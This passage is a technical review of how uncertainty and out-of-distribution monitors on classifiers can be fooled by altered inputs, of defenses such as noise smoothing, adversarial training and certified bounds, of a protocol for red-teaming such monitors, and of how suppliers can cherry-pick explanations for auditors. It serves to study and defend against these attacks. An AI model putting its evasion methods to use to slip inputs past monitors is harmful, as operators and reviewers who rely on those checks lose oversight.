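Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent. They reject two differences that Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed when introducing counterfactual explanations for automated decisions.

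One proposal was that attacks use an unsuitable distance measure, which spreads a tiny change over many features. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier. This matters for CLUE because its distance measure was chosen partly to favor changing few features. Changing fewer features makes an explanation easier to read, but doesn't show that the changes are sensible.

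Browne and Swift dispute the other proposal, that adversarial images are impossible in the real world, because some still work after being printed and photographed. They think the real difference is whether the changed features mean anything to people, as income does but an individual pixel usually doesn't.

Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different things. He points out that an image classifier that was always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. He therefore requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, but not a counterfactual. He also allows an adversarial example to be somewhat further from the original than necessary.

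Under his definition, (2, 3) is an adversarial example for the monitor, which is a classifier with the labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar". The monitor accepts (2, 3) as familiar, but its true label is "unfamiliar". By contrast, (1.75, 0) is familiar, so the monitor is correct to accept it. The definition may not apply to (2, 3) as an input to the original classifier, because only an input with a true label can be misclassified, and an input unlike anything in either class may not have one.

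On this reading, Ley and colleagues' claim holds for class labels, at least for most of their 4s, but not for the monitor. For the monitor, a confidence-raising change counts as adversarial if the input is still unfamiliar afterwards.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead treats a counterfactual as an adversarial example when the change is small enough. That criterion is reasonable for attacks that people aren't supposed to notice. It works less well for a monitor, since (4, 3) is 3.5 away from the original but just as unfamiliar as (2, 3).

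#### Searching through a generator

One might hope that a search through a generative model is enough to separate explanations from attacks. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show that it isn't. They compare C-CHVAE, which explains decisions by searching a VAE's latent space, with a method that searches a generator's latent space for "natural" adversarial examples. If both use the same generator and encoder and may change every feature, they solve the same problem:

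minimize ‖δ‖ subject to h(g(z₀ + δ)) ≠ h(x₀)

Here δ is the change to the code, g is the decoder and h is the classifier. The proof only rewrites one objective as the other, so it holds for any h, including a monitor whose outputs are "flag" and "accept".

Pawelczyk and colleagues also found this similarity in experiments on COMPAS and a data set of adult incomes. They ranked the features by how each method had changed them. The average rank correlation between the two latent-space methods was 0.90 to 1.00, depending on the data and the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.86 between C-CHVAE and two attacks that follow the gradient in input space. The search space thus affected the result more than whether a method was designed to explain or to attack. The experiments used only tabular data and fairly simple models, and they didn't include CLUE.

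*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses adversarial attacks as explanations. Its method, Counterfactual Attacks, gradually changes an image along the manifold learned by a VAE, for example to correct a 6 that the network had read as a 0. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that generating a counterfactual image can produce an adversarial attack instead, unless the change is also required to be plausible. Plausibility is hard to check when the original input is unfamiliar.

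Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation. When the input is unfamiliar, the decision maker can partly tell by checking whether the change removed the unfamiliar feature. This is easy when the input has only two features and one of them should be 0, but in a photograph, nobody may know which feature to look for.

### Errors that lie on the manifold

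Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. They generated one of their data sets, a set of letters, from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. They attacked a classifier in the usual way, by changing pixels, and then found the closest point on the manifold to each altered image, which was almost always the original letter. The changes had moved the images off the manifold at nearly a right angle, so each altered image's distance from the manifold was about the size of the change.

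This is encouraging for anyone who records the reconstruction gap. If the VAE approximates the manifold well, an ordinary attack on a familiar input should increase the gap by roughly the size of the attack. (A very small attack could still disappear among the gaps that familiar inputs have anyway.)

An attack on the monitor can start from an input that is already off the manifold. In the running example, the manifold is the line where feature 2 is 0. The change from (0.5, 3) to (2, 3) runs parallel to that line, so the distance from it stays at 3. An auditor who checked only whether the *change* led away from familiar data would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the auditor has to compare the input's own gap with the gaps of familiar inputs.

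Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold by searching the latent space of a generative model for each class. They required the original label to remain the most probable one under the true distribution, which ruled out changes that turned one character into another. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues consider them ordinary generalization errors, mistakes on inputs that could have been in the test set.

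For a monitor, such an error is a different kind of failure. The input is familiar, so accepting it as familiar is correct, and the reconstruction gap should be small. But if the classifier is confident, the monitor lets the wrong answer through. CLUE could also produce such an error by ending its search at a realistic image that the model confidently misclassifies. The running example has no errors of this kind, because both models match the true probabilities on the line where feature 2 is 0.

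Researchers disagree about how common on-manifold adversarial examples are in real data. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that approximately on-manifold examples fooled classifiers more often than off-manifold ones. This is hard to reconcile with Stutz and colleagues' difficulty in finding on-manifold examples. Both studies had to approximate the manifold for real images, and their approximations differed. Stutz and colleagues concede that some of their examples, including an irregular letter A, aren't strictly on the true manifold. An example described as on-manifold may therefore lie only on a model's approximation of the manifold.

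*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that some misclassified inputs also look ambiguous to people, which makes those errors more excusable than others. The adversarial errors of a network trained with noisy pixels were almost as excusable as its ordinary ones. A monitor should arguably flag ambiguous inputs and leave the decision to a person, but the person never sees an input if a change has made the model confident about it.

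#### When the decoder produces the unfamiliar input

A search that never leaves the decoder's outputs can also end on an unfamiliar input. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST, decoded points from across that space and measured a classifier's uncertainty about each image. It estimated this uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. In some regions the images were essentially nonsense, yet the classifier was very confident about them, classifying one as a 2.

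Antorán and colleagues' classifier, in contrast, was uncertain about badly decoded digits. The difference may be due to how they sampled the weights, which was with a faster variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slower but comes close to exact Bayesian inference. On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was uncertain in the regions where dropout was wrongly confident. Combining several dropout networks also helped, but only partly. CLUE therefore probably gives less protection from nonsense counterfactuals on a dropout network than the original experiments suggest.

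### How much room there is

If only a few unfamiliar inputs had low uncertainty, a change would rarely lead to one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates, for each class, the size of the set of inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. With ten classes, the entropy for these inputs is at most 0.545 nats, so the set is close to what a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would accept.

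They sampled the set by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, then measured how many directions the samples varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples of a class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real images of the class varied in about 10. Most of the samples looked like noise to a person. Even for the most attack-resistant networks they tested, the samples varied in about 250 directions.

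Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so almost all the inputs such a network is confident about are unfamiliar. But these were single networks. Averaging over many sampled networks should shrink the set of inputs that get confident predictions, since the networks are unlikely to agree about all of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

Averaging doesn't remove the problem in the running example. The familiar inputs lie on a line, but the accepted inputs fill large parts of the plane. If feature 2 is 3 or more, the monitor accepts any input whose feature 1 is greater than about 0.2 plus half of feature 2. That limit is about 1.7 when feature 2 is 3, and about 50.2 when feature 2 is 100. So however unfamiliar the value of feature 2 is, some value of feature 1 will get the input accepted.

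### What a manipulator would have to know and control

To turn (0.5, 3) into (2, 3), a manipulator has to know that the model becomes more confident as feature 1 moves away from 0. The exact threshold is less important, because increasing feature 1 further leaves a wider margin. They also have to know that the monitor uses entropy, because the same change wouldn't fool a monitor based on the gap between the two models' logits.

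How easily someone could learn these things depends on their access to the model. Freiesleben distinguishes white-box access, where a person can inspect the whole model, from black-box access, where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. CLUE needs white-box access, which the people who run a monitor usually have and outsiders usually don't. Freiesleben notes that research on attacks has also tended to assume white-box access. An outsider may therefore be unable to repeat an attack that succeeded in a paper.

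Explanations can narrow this difference. Freiesleben notes that a counterfactual may disclose enough about a model to help someone deceive it. Showing CLUE's output to an internal reviewer carries little risk of this, but an operator should have a good reason to show it to the people whose inputs the monitor checks, because they can learn from it which changes make the model confident.

The manipulator must also control the right features. In the running example, they need to set feature 1 freely while feature 2 stays at 3. This is easy if they can edit the numbers just before the model receives them, and harder if they can only change the object that a sensor measures. Freiesleben describes someone who wants to fool a postal service's digit reader with altered digits on parcels. They would have to print the digits, and the printer, background and camera angle would all affect what the model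 received.

Lastly, the change must preserve whatever the manipulator wants to get past the monitor. In the running example, someone who wants an object with a second feature of 3 accepted gains nothing by changing that feature to 0. They can change only feature 1, which can lower the entropy as far as they like but leaves the reconstruction gap at 3. In real inputs, the features that affect entropy are rarely so separate from those that affect the reconstruction gap, and the VAE may rebuild every feature of an unfamiliar object.

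## Making the monitor harder to fool

Getting (0.5, 3) past the monitor took a change of 1.21, which is large compared with the distance of 4 between the two classes. Fooling an image classifier usually takes a much smaller change. Franco, Korth and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023). The network's softmax confidence detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 94.6%. When each pixel of those images was changed by up to 1% of the brightness range, the AUROC fell to 24.5%, far worse than guessing. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 98.8% on the unchanged images, but only to 37.9% on the changed ones.

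Besides evading detection, an attacker can try to cause false alarms by altering familiar inputs to make the model unsure about them. Enough false alarms can overwhelm the reviewers. Most tests cap the change δ at ε per pixel. A common cap is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

### Scoring noisy copies

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose ROSS, a detector that needs no retraining. (Stoica and Lomuscio also worked on the counterfactual-distance detector.) The idea is that familiar inputs keep roughly the same score when someone adds a little noise, while the scores of unfamiliar inputs jump around. ROSS works as follows:

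1. Make N copies of the input and add random noise to each.
2. Compute an ordinary detection score for every copy, with high scores for familiar inputs.
3. Take the median of these scores, S_med, and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from S_med.
4. If S_med is above S₉₅, the level that 95% of familiar validation inputs exceed, add a bonus for stability.

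The final score is

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) × (1 + λ / MAD)

The bonus has a threshold because some very unfamiliar inputs get low scores that hardly vary, and rewarding their stability would make them look familiar. Stoica and colleagues used 25 copies, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ = 0.05.

In the running example, let the base score be the larger of the two averaged class probabilities. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to the monitor's threshold of 0.5 nats, so let S₉₅ be 0.80. Instead of adding random noise, shift feature 1 by −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The evading input (2, 3) then gets scores of 0.774, 0.822, 0.865, 0.901 and 0.929. Their median is 0.865, and the median distance from it is 0.043. The ROSS score is

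0.80 + 0.065 × (1 + 0.05 / 0.043) = 0.94

| Input | Median score | MAD | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 0.982 | 0.0086 | 2.04 |
| (0.5, 3), unfamiliar | 0.551 | 0.0273 | 0.55 |
| (2, 3), altered to evade | 0.865 | 0.0429 | 0.94 |
| (4, 3), unfamiliar | 0.997 | 0.0016 | 7.02 |

The bonus widens the gap between (2, 3) and the familiar input. It also makes (4, 3) look safer than anything else in the table, because the model is confident and stable there. Noise can expose an input where the model is unstable, but the model is stable in much of the region that the monitor wrongly accepts.

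An input's ROSS score is also above S₉₅ exactly when its median is, so the bonus doesn't change which inputs pass a monitor with its threshold at S₉₅, and (2, 3) still passes. Yet on CIFAR-10, the reported FPR95 fell from 53.8% with the median alone to 45.8% with ROSS. Under the formula, this can happen only if S₉₅ differed from the 5th percentile of the test images' scores, perhaps because it came from separate validation images.

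#### Results with and without an attack

The next table gives AUROCs, in percent, when the attacker alters unfamiliar images to evade detection. GEN is a score based on generalized entropy, and PRO is an earlier defense that perturbs each input to lower its score before classifying it as familiar or unfamiliar.

| Familiar data | Detector | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
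| CIFAR-10 | GEN | not given | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PRO with fDBD | not given | 74.9 | 47.6 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROSS with GEN | 84.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROSS with fDBD | 86.6 | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN | not given | 47.0 | 23.3 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PRO with fDBD | not given | 50.8 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ROSS with GEN | 69.8 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 43.9 |
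| CIFAR-100 | ROSS with fDBD | not given | 65.4 | 58.5 | 44.7 |

The advertised gain of up to 40 points is the difference between an AUROC of 19.6% and one of 58.8% on CIFAR-10. That is a real improvement, but 58.8% is not far above guessing, and 82% of the altered images still passed at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, ROSS ended up below 50%. ROSS protected about equally well against the opposite attack, with an AUROC of 59.1% when the attacker altered familiar CIFAR-10 images to cause false alarms.

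It isn't clear how much of this protection comes from measuring stability. Used alone on unaltered images, the stability measure had an AUROC of 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, so familiar images were usually less stable than unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, ROSS did no better than the median by itself. The median may account for most of the protection, but the comparison under attack doesn't include it alone.

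The noise level sets how much clean performance an operator gives up. These AUROCs are for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | No attack | Evasion, 4/255 | Evasion, 8/255 | False alarms, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 18.9 | 44.8 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 50.5 | 55.8 |

When the noise level rises from 0.025 to 0.1, 46% of ordinary unfamiliar images pass instead of 32%, even if nobody attacks, though Stoica and colleagues call the clean loss at 0.1 minimal. A noise level of 0.05 looks like the better choice where attacks are unlikely. The extra computing time is small, at 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6, because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together. For a Bayesian network with 300 sampled sets of weights, like the one Antorán and colleagues used, 25 copies would mean 7,500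 evaluations per input.

#### Opponents who know about the noise

The main attacks on ROSS followed the gradient of the base score and ignored the noise. An attacker who knows the defense would try to raise the score that remains after the noise. The standard way to do this is to average the gradient over many random draws at each step, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Without this averaging, an attack can make any randomized defense look stronger than it is, because a single gradient may be too erratic to follow even when the averaged score is easy to change.

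Stoica and colleagues ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that at low noise the base score gives a more precise direction, while averaged gradients are noisy estimates. That may be right, but an informed opponent can also use the ordinary attack, so the best informed attack can't be weaker. The result suggests that the search did not find the best attack. A more convincing test would start from the ordinary attack's result, improve it with many more noise draws, and cover both data sets and the larger budget. Until then, the figures in the tables are best read as upper limits on how well ROSS withstands a determined opponent.

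### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each step, it finds the most damaging change within the budget and trains the network on the result:

minimize over w the average of max_δ loss(f(x + δ), y)

The aim is to protect the label, but Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it protects the uncertainty as well. Suppose the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the prediction by β. In their two-class analysis, the best prediction is then no longer z but

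α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to an even split. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the prediction becomes 0.82 and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471 nats. An attacker who wants low entropy has further to go. So does the operator, though, because a familiar input like this one now sits just below a threshold of 0.5 nats. Anyone who retrains this way has to set the threshold again.

Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker could push the entropy up and down for 23 adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of success, was an unreliable guide. One CIFAR-10 network with 52% robust accuracy had an average range of 0.34 nats, while another with 64% had a range of 0.92. (They set aside a network with an even smaller range, because its design hides the gradients that the attacks rely on.)

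They also mixed 8,000 familiar images with 800 unfamiliar ones and altered the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy, with a budget of 8/255. For images from new CIFAR-100 classes, one network's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.642. For the network with the range of 0.92, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348, and every altered image passed at the 95% threshold. Most of the networks resisted the attack better than undefended ones, but some were poor detectors even without it. One had an AUROC of only 0.602 on unaltered handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. The study used only single networks, so it didn't measure epistemic uncertainty under attack.

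#### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, confirm that improving a model's accuracy under attack does not always make its uncertainty more useful. They score uncertainty with AUGRC, which summarizes the risk of accepting a wrong answer across all thresholds, so lower is better. One recent training method was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%, averaged over clean and attacked images), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85).

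Their own method, EV-AT, has the network output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class k. The class probabilities are

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S, where S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

The same probabilities can come from different amounts of evidence. With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.9, and so does evidence of 89 and 9, but S is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. During training, an attacker tries to change the logarithms of the values e_k + 1 as much as possible, and the network learns to keep them stable. Keeping them stable protects both the probabilities and the total evidence.

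EV-AT raised average accuracy from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52, compared with the best earlier trade-off. It needs no more computation than ordinary adversarial training. However, its rejection rule uses only the entropy of the probabilities, so it treats S = 10 and S = 100 alike. The tests used familiar images, with attacks meant to cause wrong labels. EV-AT is therefore a good candidate for a monitor meant to stop confident mistakes, but nobody has shown that it catches altered unfamiliar inputs.

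### Retraining on counterfactuals

CLUE's search goes from an uncertain input to a confident one, and retraining can use the images in between. In *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation* (2023), Singla, Murali and colleagues trained a generator to turn a cat gradually into a dog and gave each image a soft label, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. They then fine-tuned an overconfident classifier on 30% generated and 70% real images, so that its confidence would change more gradually between the classes.

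Retraining helped a little with unfamiliar classes that resemble the training data (near-OOD classes). The AUROC of the classifier's entropy rose from 0.86 to 0.94 for unseen digits and from 0.67 to 0.72 for unseen kinds of skin lesion. However, 89% of the unseen lesions still passed at the 95% threshold, and accuracy on familiar lesions fell from 85.9% to 81.2%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had higher AUROCs on all four near-OOD tests and didn't need a generator.

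The larger gains came from the discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to tell generated images from real ones. Singla and colleagues used it to reject images far from the training data. For celebrity portraits given to the skin-lesion classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The retrained classifier also resisted three standard attacks on its labels better than the original did, but they didn't test attacks on its entropy or on the discriminator.

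In the running example, training on generated images isn't enough. A generator that has learned the training data always sets feature 2 to 0, so its images can't teach the model anything about (2, 3). Adding (2, 3) with an even label would help, but that is outlier exposure, which still depends on which outliers the trainer picks.

### Looking for attacks in batches

Twenty altered inputs may look unusual as a group even if each one looks normal alone. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones. One statistic measures how widely the network's internal features spread, and another measures how those features vary when a little noise is added to each input. To set the threshold, the method pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pool at random many times, and records how large the combined statistic gets by chance.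 This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, so an operator who tests 100 clean batches a day should expect up to about five false alarms.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 batches that the method flagged after an attacker altered images with a budget of 4/255. The informed attacker also tried to minimize the statistic in that column.

| Batch | Attacker | Spread only | Noise response only | Both |
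|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 altered | ordinary | 100 | 48.6 | 100 |
| 10 altered | informed | 18.6 | 38.8 | 81.8 |
| 20 altered | informed | 32.6 | 71.4 | 99.8 |
| 10 altered, 40 clean | ordinary | 77.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |

The combination works far better against an informed attacker than either statistic alone. But when most of the batch is clean, adding the weaker statistic makes detection worse. An attacker who needs only one input accepted can hide it among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the method will flag that batch no more often than a clean batch.

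The altered images were familiar, so the results don't show how well the method would catch altered unfamiliar inputs. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also trigger the method. A batch test helps detect repeated attempts to fool the monitor, but it can't replace a decision about each input.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no change to the input up to a given size can push the score past a limit, whereas a failed attack leaves open the possibility that a better one would succeed. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) obtains a certificate with interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on the values in each part of the network when every pixel may vary by up to ε. Training then lowers the upper bound on the network's confidence around example outliers.

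In the running example, if each feature of (0.5, 3) may change by up to 0.2, each model's logit can rise or fall by at most 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. The logits are then at most 4.6 and −1.4, and the average probability of the right-hand class stays between 0.518 and 0.594. The entropy therefore stays above 0.67 nats, so the monitor is certain to flag the input. The same calculation guarantees a flag for changes of up to 0.80 per feature, and an actual evasion exists at 0.81. In a deep network the intervals widen from layer to layer, and in large networks they become too wide to be useful.

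*ProoD*, the method in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), avoids bounding the main classifier. It trains a small certified discriminator that estimates q, the probability that an input is familiar, and mixes the classifier's output with an even split over the K classes:

p(y | x) = q p(y | x, familiar) + (1 − q) / K

With ten classes and q = 0.1, no label can get more than 0.1 + 0.9 / 10 = 0.19, however confident the classifier is. Franco and colleagues added a diffusion model that removes noise from the input before it reaches the classifier, and called the result DISTRO. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel:

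| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0 | 94.6 | 24.5 | 0 |
| ACET (adversarial training on outliers) | 91.5 | 97.2 | 93.0 | 0 |
| GOOD (Bitterwolf and colleagues) | 90.1 | 93.1 | 78.1 | 57.5 |
| ProoD | 95.5 | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| DISTRO | 95.5 | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For ACET, those columns are so far apart that the worst case is almost unknown. DISTRO's advantage over ProoD under attack may be smaller than it looks, because its guarantee is no better and, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective. The guarantees are also weak at a practical threshold. When 95% of familiar images were accepted, neither ProoD nor DISTRO could guarantee catching any of the altered images, while GOOD could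 guarantee catching about 28%. The allowed changes were also less than a third of 8/255, a size at which, according to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), certified defenses can't compete with adversarial training.

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate for any network by averaging its output over noisy copies. If G(x) is the averaged confidence and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, a step in Franco and colleagues' proof shows that

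G(x + δ) ≤ G(x) + √(2/π) ‖δ‖ / σ

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. With their σ of 0.12, a change of length 0.05 can raise the confidence by at most 0.33. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a single brightness step already has a length of 0.22, for which the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The guarantee also covers only the averaged network, holds with high probability and not certainty, and took 10,000 noisy copies per input.

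Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO with a related bound, but this figure calls for caution. They gave a score of 0 to every input where no class got more than half the probability, although their theorem doesn't bound the score for those inputs.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that smoothing can certify the average of any bounded function. Entropy is bounded by ln K, so an operator could certify an entropy monitor directly. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) takes a similar approach to conformal prediction, bounding how far the worst allowed change could lower an input's score.

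### Adding an independent check

If the monitor also flags any input with a reconstruction gap above 1, it catches (2, 3). The attacker then has to lower feature 2 to 1 while raising feature 1, and ends near (0.85, 1), where the entropy is 0.497 nats. The total change is 2.35 instead of 1.21. A stricter limit on the gap forces the attacker to remove more of what made the input unfamiliar, and if feature 2 has to be 0, nothing unfamiliar remains in the input.

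Two checks also produce more false alarms than one. If each accepts 95% of familiar inputs and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 90% pass both. To keep 95% overall, each has to accept about 97.5%, and both then miss more unfamiliar inputs. Two checks that each miss 30% of unfamiliar inputs would together miss 9% if their mistakes were unrelated. But they may miss the same 30%, and an attacker will look for inputs that both miss, so the operator can't rely on multiplying the miss rates.

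Entropy and the reconstruction gap both fail at (10, 0), even without an attack. They can also both fail if the VAE and the classifier share features, since one blind spot then affects both models. An attacker who knows both models can lower the two scores at once by following a combined gradient. The results for USAD suggest that this is harder than lowering either score alone, but there seem to be no published joint attacks on an entropy monitor and CLUE's VAE, so nobody knows how much harder it is.

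Someone who already runs CLUE should start with the reconstruction gap and the check on the VAE's codes. Adversarial training is worth the trouble if people have a reason to alter inputs and the operator can retrain the classifier. ROSS is the easier option when retraining isn't possible.

### A protocol for testing the monitor

1. Write down what the opponent knows (the classifier, the score, the threshold, the VAE, the use of noise), which features they can change and by how much, and how many attempts they get. Test at least one opponent who knows everything except the random draws.
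2. Set all thresholds on unaltered familiar inputs and then leave them alone. Recomputing a 95% threshold on altered familiar inputs would hide the false alarms that the attack causes.
3. Measure evasion and false alarms separately. For evasion, check that each altered input is still unfamiliar, since an attack that turns (0.5, 3) into (1.75, 0) hasn't fooled anyone.
4. Attack the whole monitor, including every check that can raise an alarm. If the defense uses noise, average over many draws and increase their number until the result stops changing.
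5. Run simpler attacks too, including ones on the base score and ones that use only the monitor's outputs. For each input, count the most successful attack.
6. Look for signs of a failed attack. Success should rise with the budget and reach nearly 100% when the budget is unlimited, and an informed attack should never do worse than an uninformed one.
7. Repeat the test with several kinds of unfamiliar input that played no part in training or tuning, and report each kind separately.
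8. Put the clean results beside the attacked ones: accuracy, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, the share of familiar inputs flagged, and the time per input. For a certified method, add the budget that the certificate covers and its probability of error.

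## When the explanation itself is manipulated

So far, the opponent has been someone who alters the input. But a company that has to explain its model's uncertainty to an auditor may prefer some explanations to others, and the people who receive explanations can use them to look better than they are.

### Choosing which true explanation to show

Antorán and colleagues found more than one true explanation for the woman over 45 in COMPAS, so a supplier could easily be selective. Showing only the one that removes her prior conviction and reduces the charge would suggest that the uncertainty comes from her criminal record. The one that makes her male and younger suggests that it depends on her sex and age, which a regulator would probably want to know.

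The supplier could even defend the choice on technical grounds. In CLUE's distance, each changed category adds 2, so changing her sex and age range adds 4. Changing the charge adds 2, and removing one conviction adds less than 2 unless the number of convictions hardly varies in the data. The harmless-looking explanation is therefore probably closer to the original input. If the rule were to change as few features as possible, both explanations would change two, and the supplier could choose between them.

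*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the provider's own rule. In the paper's example, a bank says it prefers explanations with few changes. It tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, although a single change, from female to male, would have reversed the decision.

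A bank can follow a rule for selecting counterfactuals and still get the one it wants if it chooses the rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues give an example of another rejected woman with five counterfactuals. Counting changed features favors the one that changes her income and gender. Measuring distance on rescaled features narrowly favors one that gives her a permanent job and makes her slightly richer and older (a distance of 1.025 versus 1.044). An auditor who saw only one of these rules would have no reason to object to it.

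*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) points out that providers can also switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a random method until it gives the result they want. For one rejected credit applicant, one algorithm changed only the bank account feature, another changed only "other investments", and a third changed all 14 features.

#### What an auditor can detect

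An auditor who has the code, data and random seeds can rerun the search. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimize distance, rerunning the search exposed the manipulation. When it claimed to minimize the number of changes, rerunning the search exposed the manipulation in none of the first 10 cases and only 8 of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor needs to check about 36 random cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one that exposes it.

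Quality scores cannot replace rerunning the search. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. The method stops at the first counterfactual that works, so restricting the search can prevent unnecessary changes.

For CLUE, the auditor can demand a diverse set of explanations, such as one generated by Ley and colleagues' ∇-CLUE. This makes an alternative explanation harder to hide but doesn't guarantee that it appears, because a set can score as diverse even if none of its explanations changes the person's sex.

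A more direct test is to change the sensitive features of each flagged record and see whether the uncertainty falls. The auditor only needs to be able to query the model. COMPAS has seven features, so there are only 21 pairs to try. When a dataset has hundreds of features, the auditor can't try every combination, and other features can act as proxies for the sensitive ones.

An audit should include explanations that change a person's sex, though suppliers may object that nobody can act on advice to do so. That is a good reason to leave such changes out of advice only. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) treats auditing a model and advising people as separate goals, and an auditor should insist on a separate set of explanations for each.

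### Choosing the parts of the method

A supplier can also set up CLUE so that unwelcome explanations never appear. The supplier usually chooses the VAE, the distance measure, the weight λ_x and the starting point, and each choice can change which features CLUE attributes the uncertainty to. The table shows three explanations of (0.5, 3) in the running example, all for the same classifier.

| VAE and settings | Counterfactual | Change shown to the auditor | Entropy |
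|---|---|---|---|
| One-number code, λ_x = 0.2 | (1.75, 0) | feature 1 up 1.25, feature 2 down 3 | 0.132 |
| One-number code, λ_x = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | feature 2 down 3 | 0.582 |
| Two-number code, λ_x = 0.2, search starts at (3, 3) | about (2.9, 3) | feature 1 up 2.4 | 0.130 |

The auditor should reject the second explanation because its entropy is still above the monitor's threshold of 0.5. The third passes that check but attributes the uncertainty only to feature 1, although feature 2 makes the input unfamiliar. It also has a lower CLUE objective value than the first, so the supplier could present it as the better result.

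The remedy is to fix all these choices before anyone sees the cases. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the random seeds in advance and stating the computing budget in iterations, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. It is even safer for the auditor to train the VAE on data the supplier didn't select. This takes skill and suitable data, and the auditor's VAE may have its own blind spots.

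If the supplier chooses the procedure, rerunning it shows only that it produces the reported explanation. The supplier may have tried many other procedures first without disclosing them. An auditor can prevent this by choosing and publishing the procedure, but the supplier can then train a model to do well on it.

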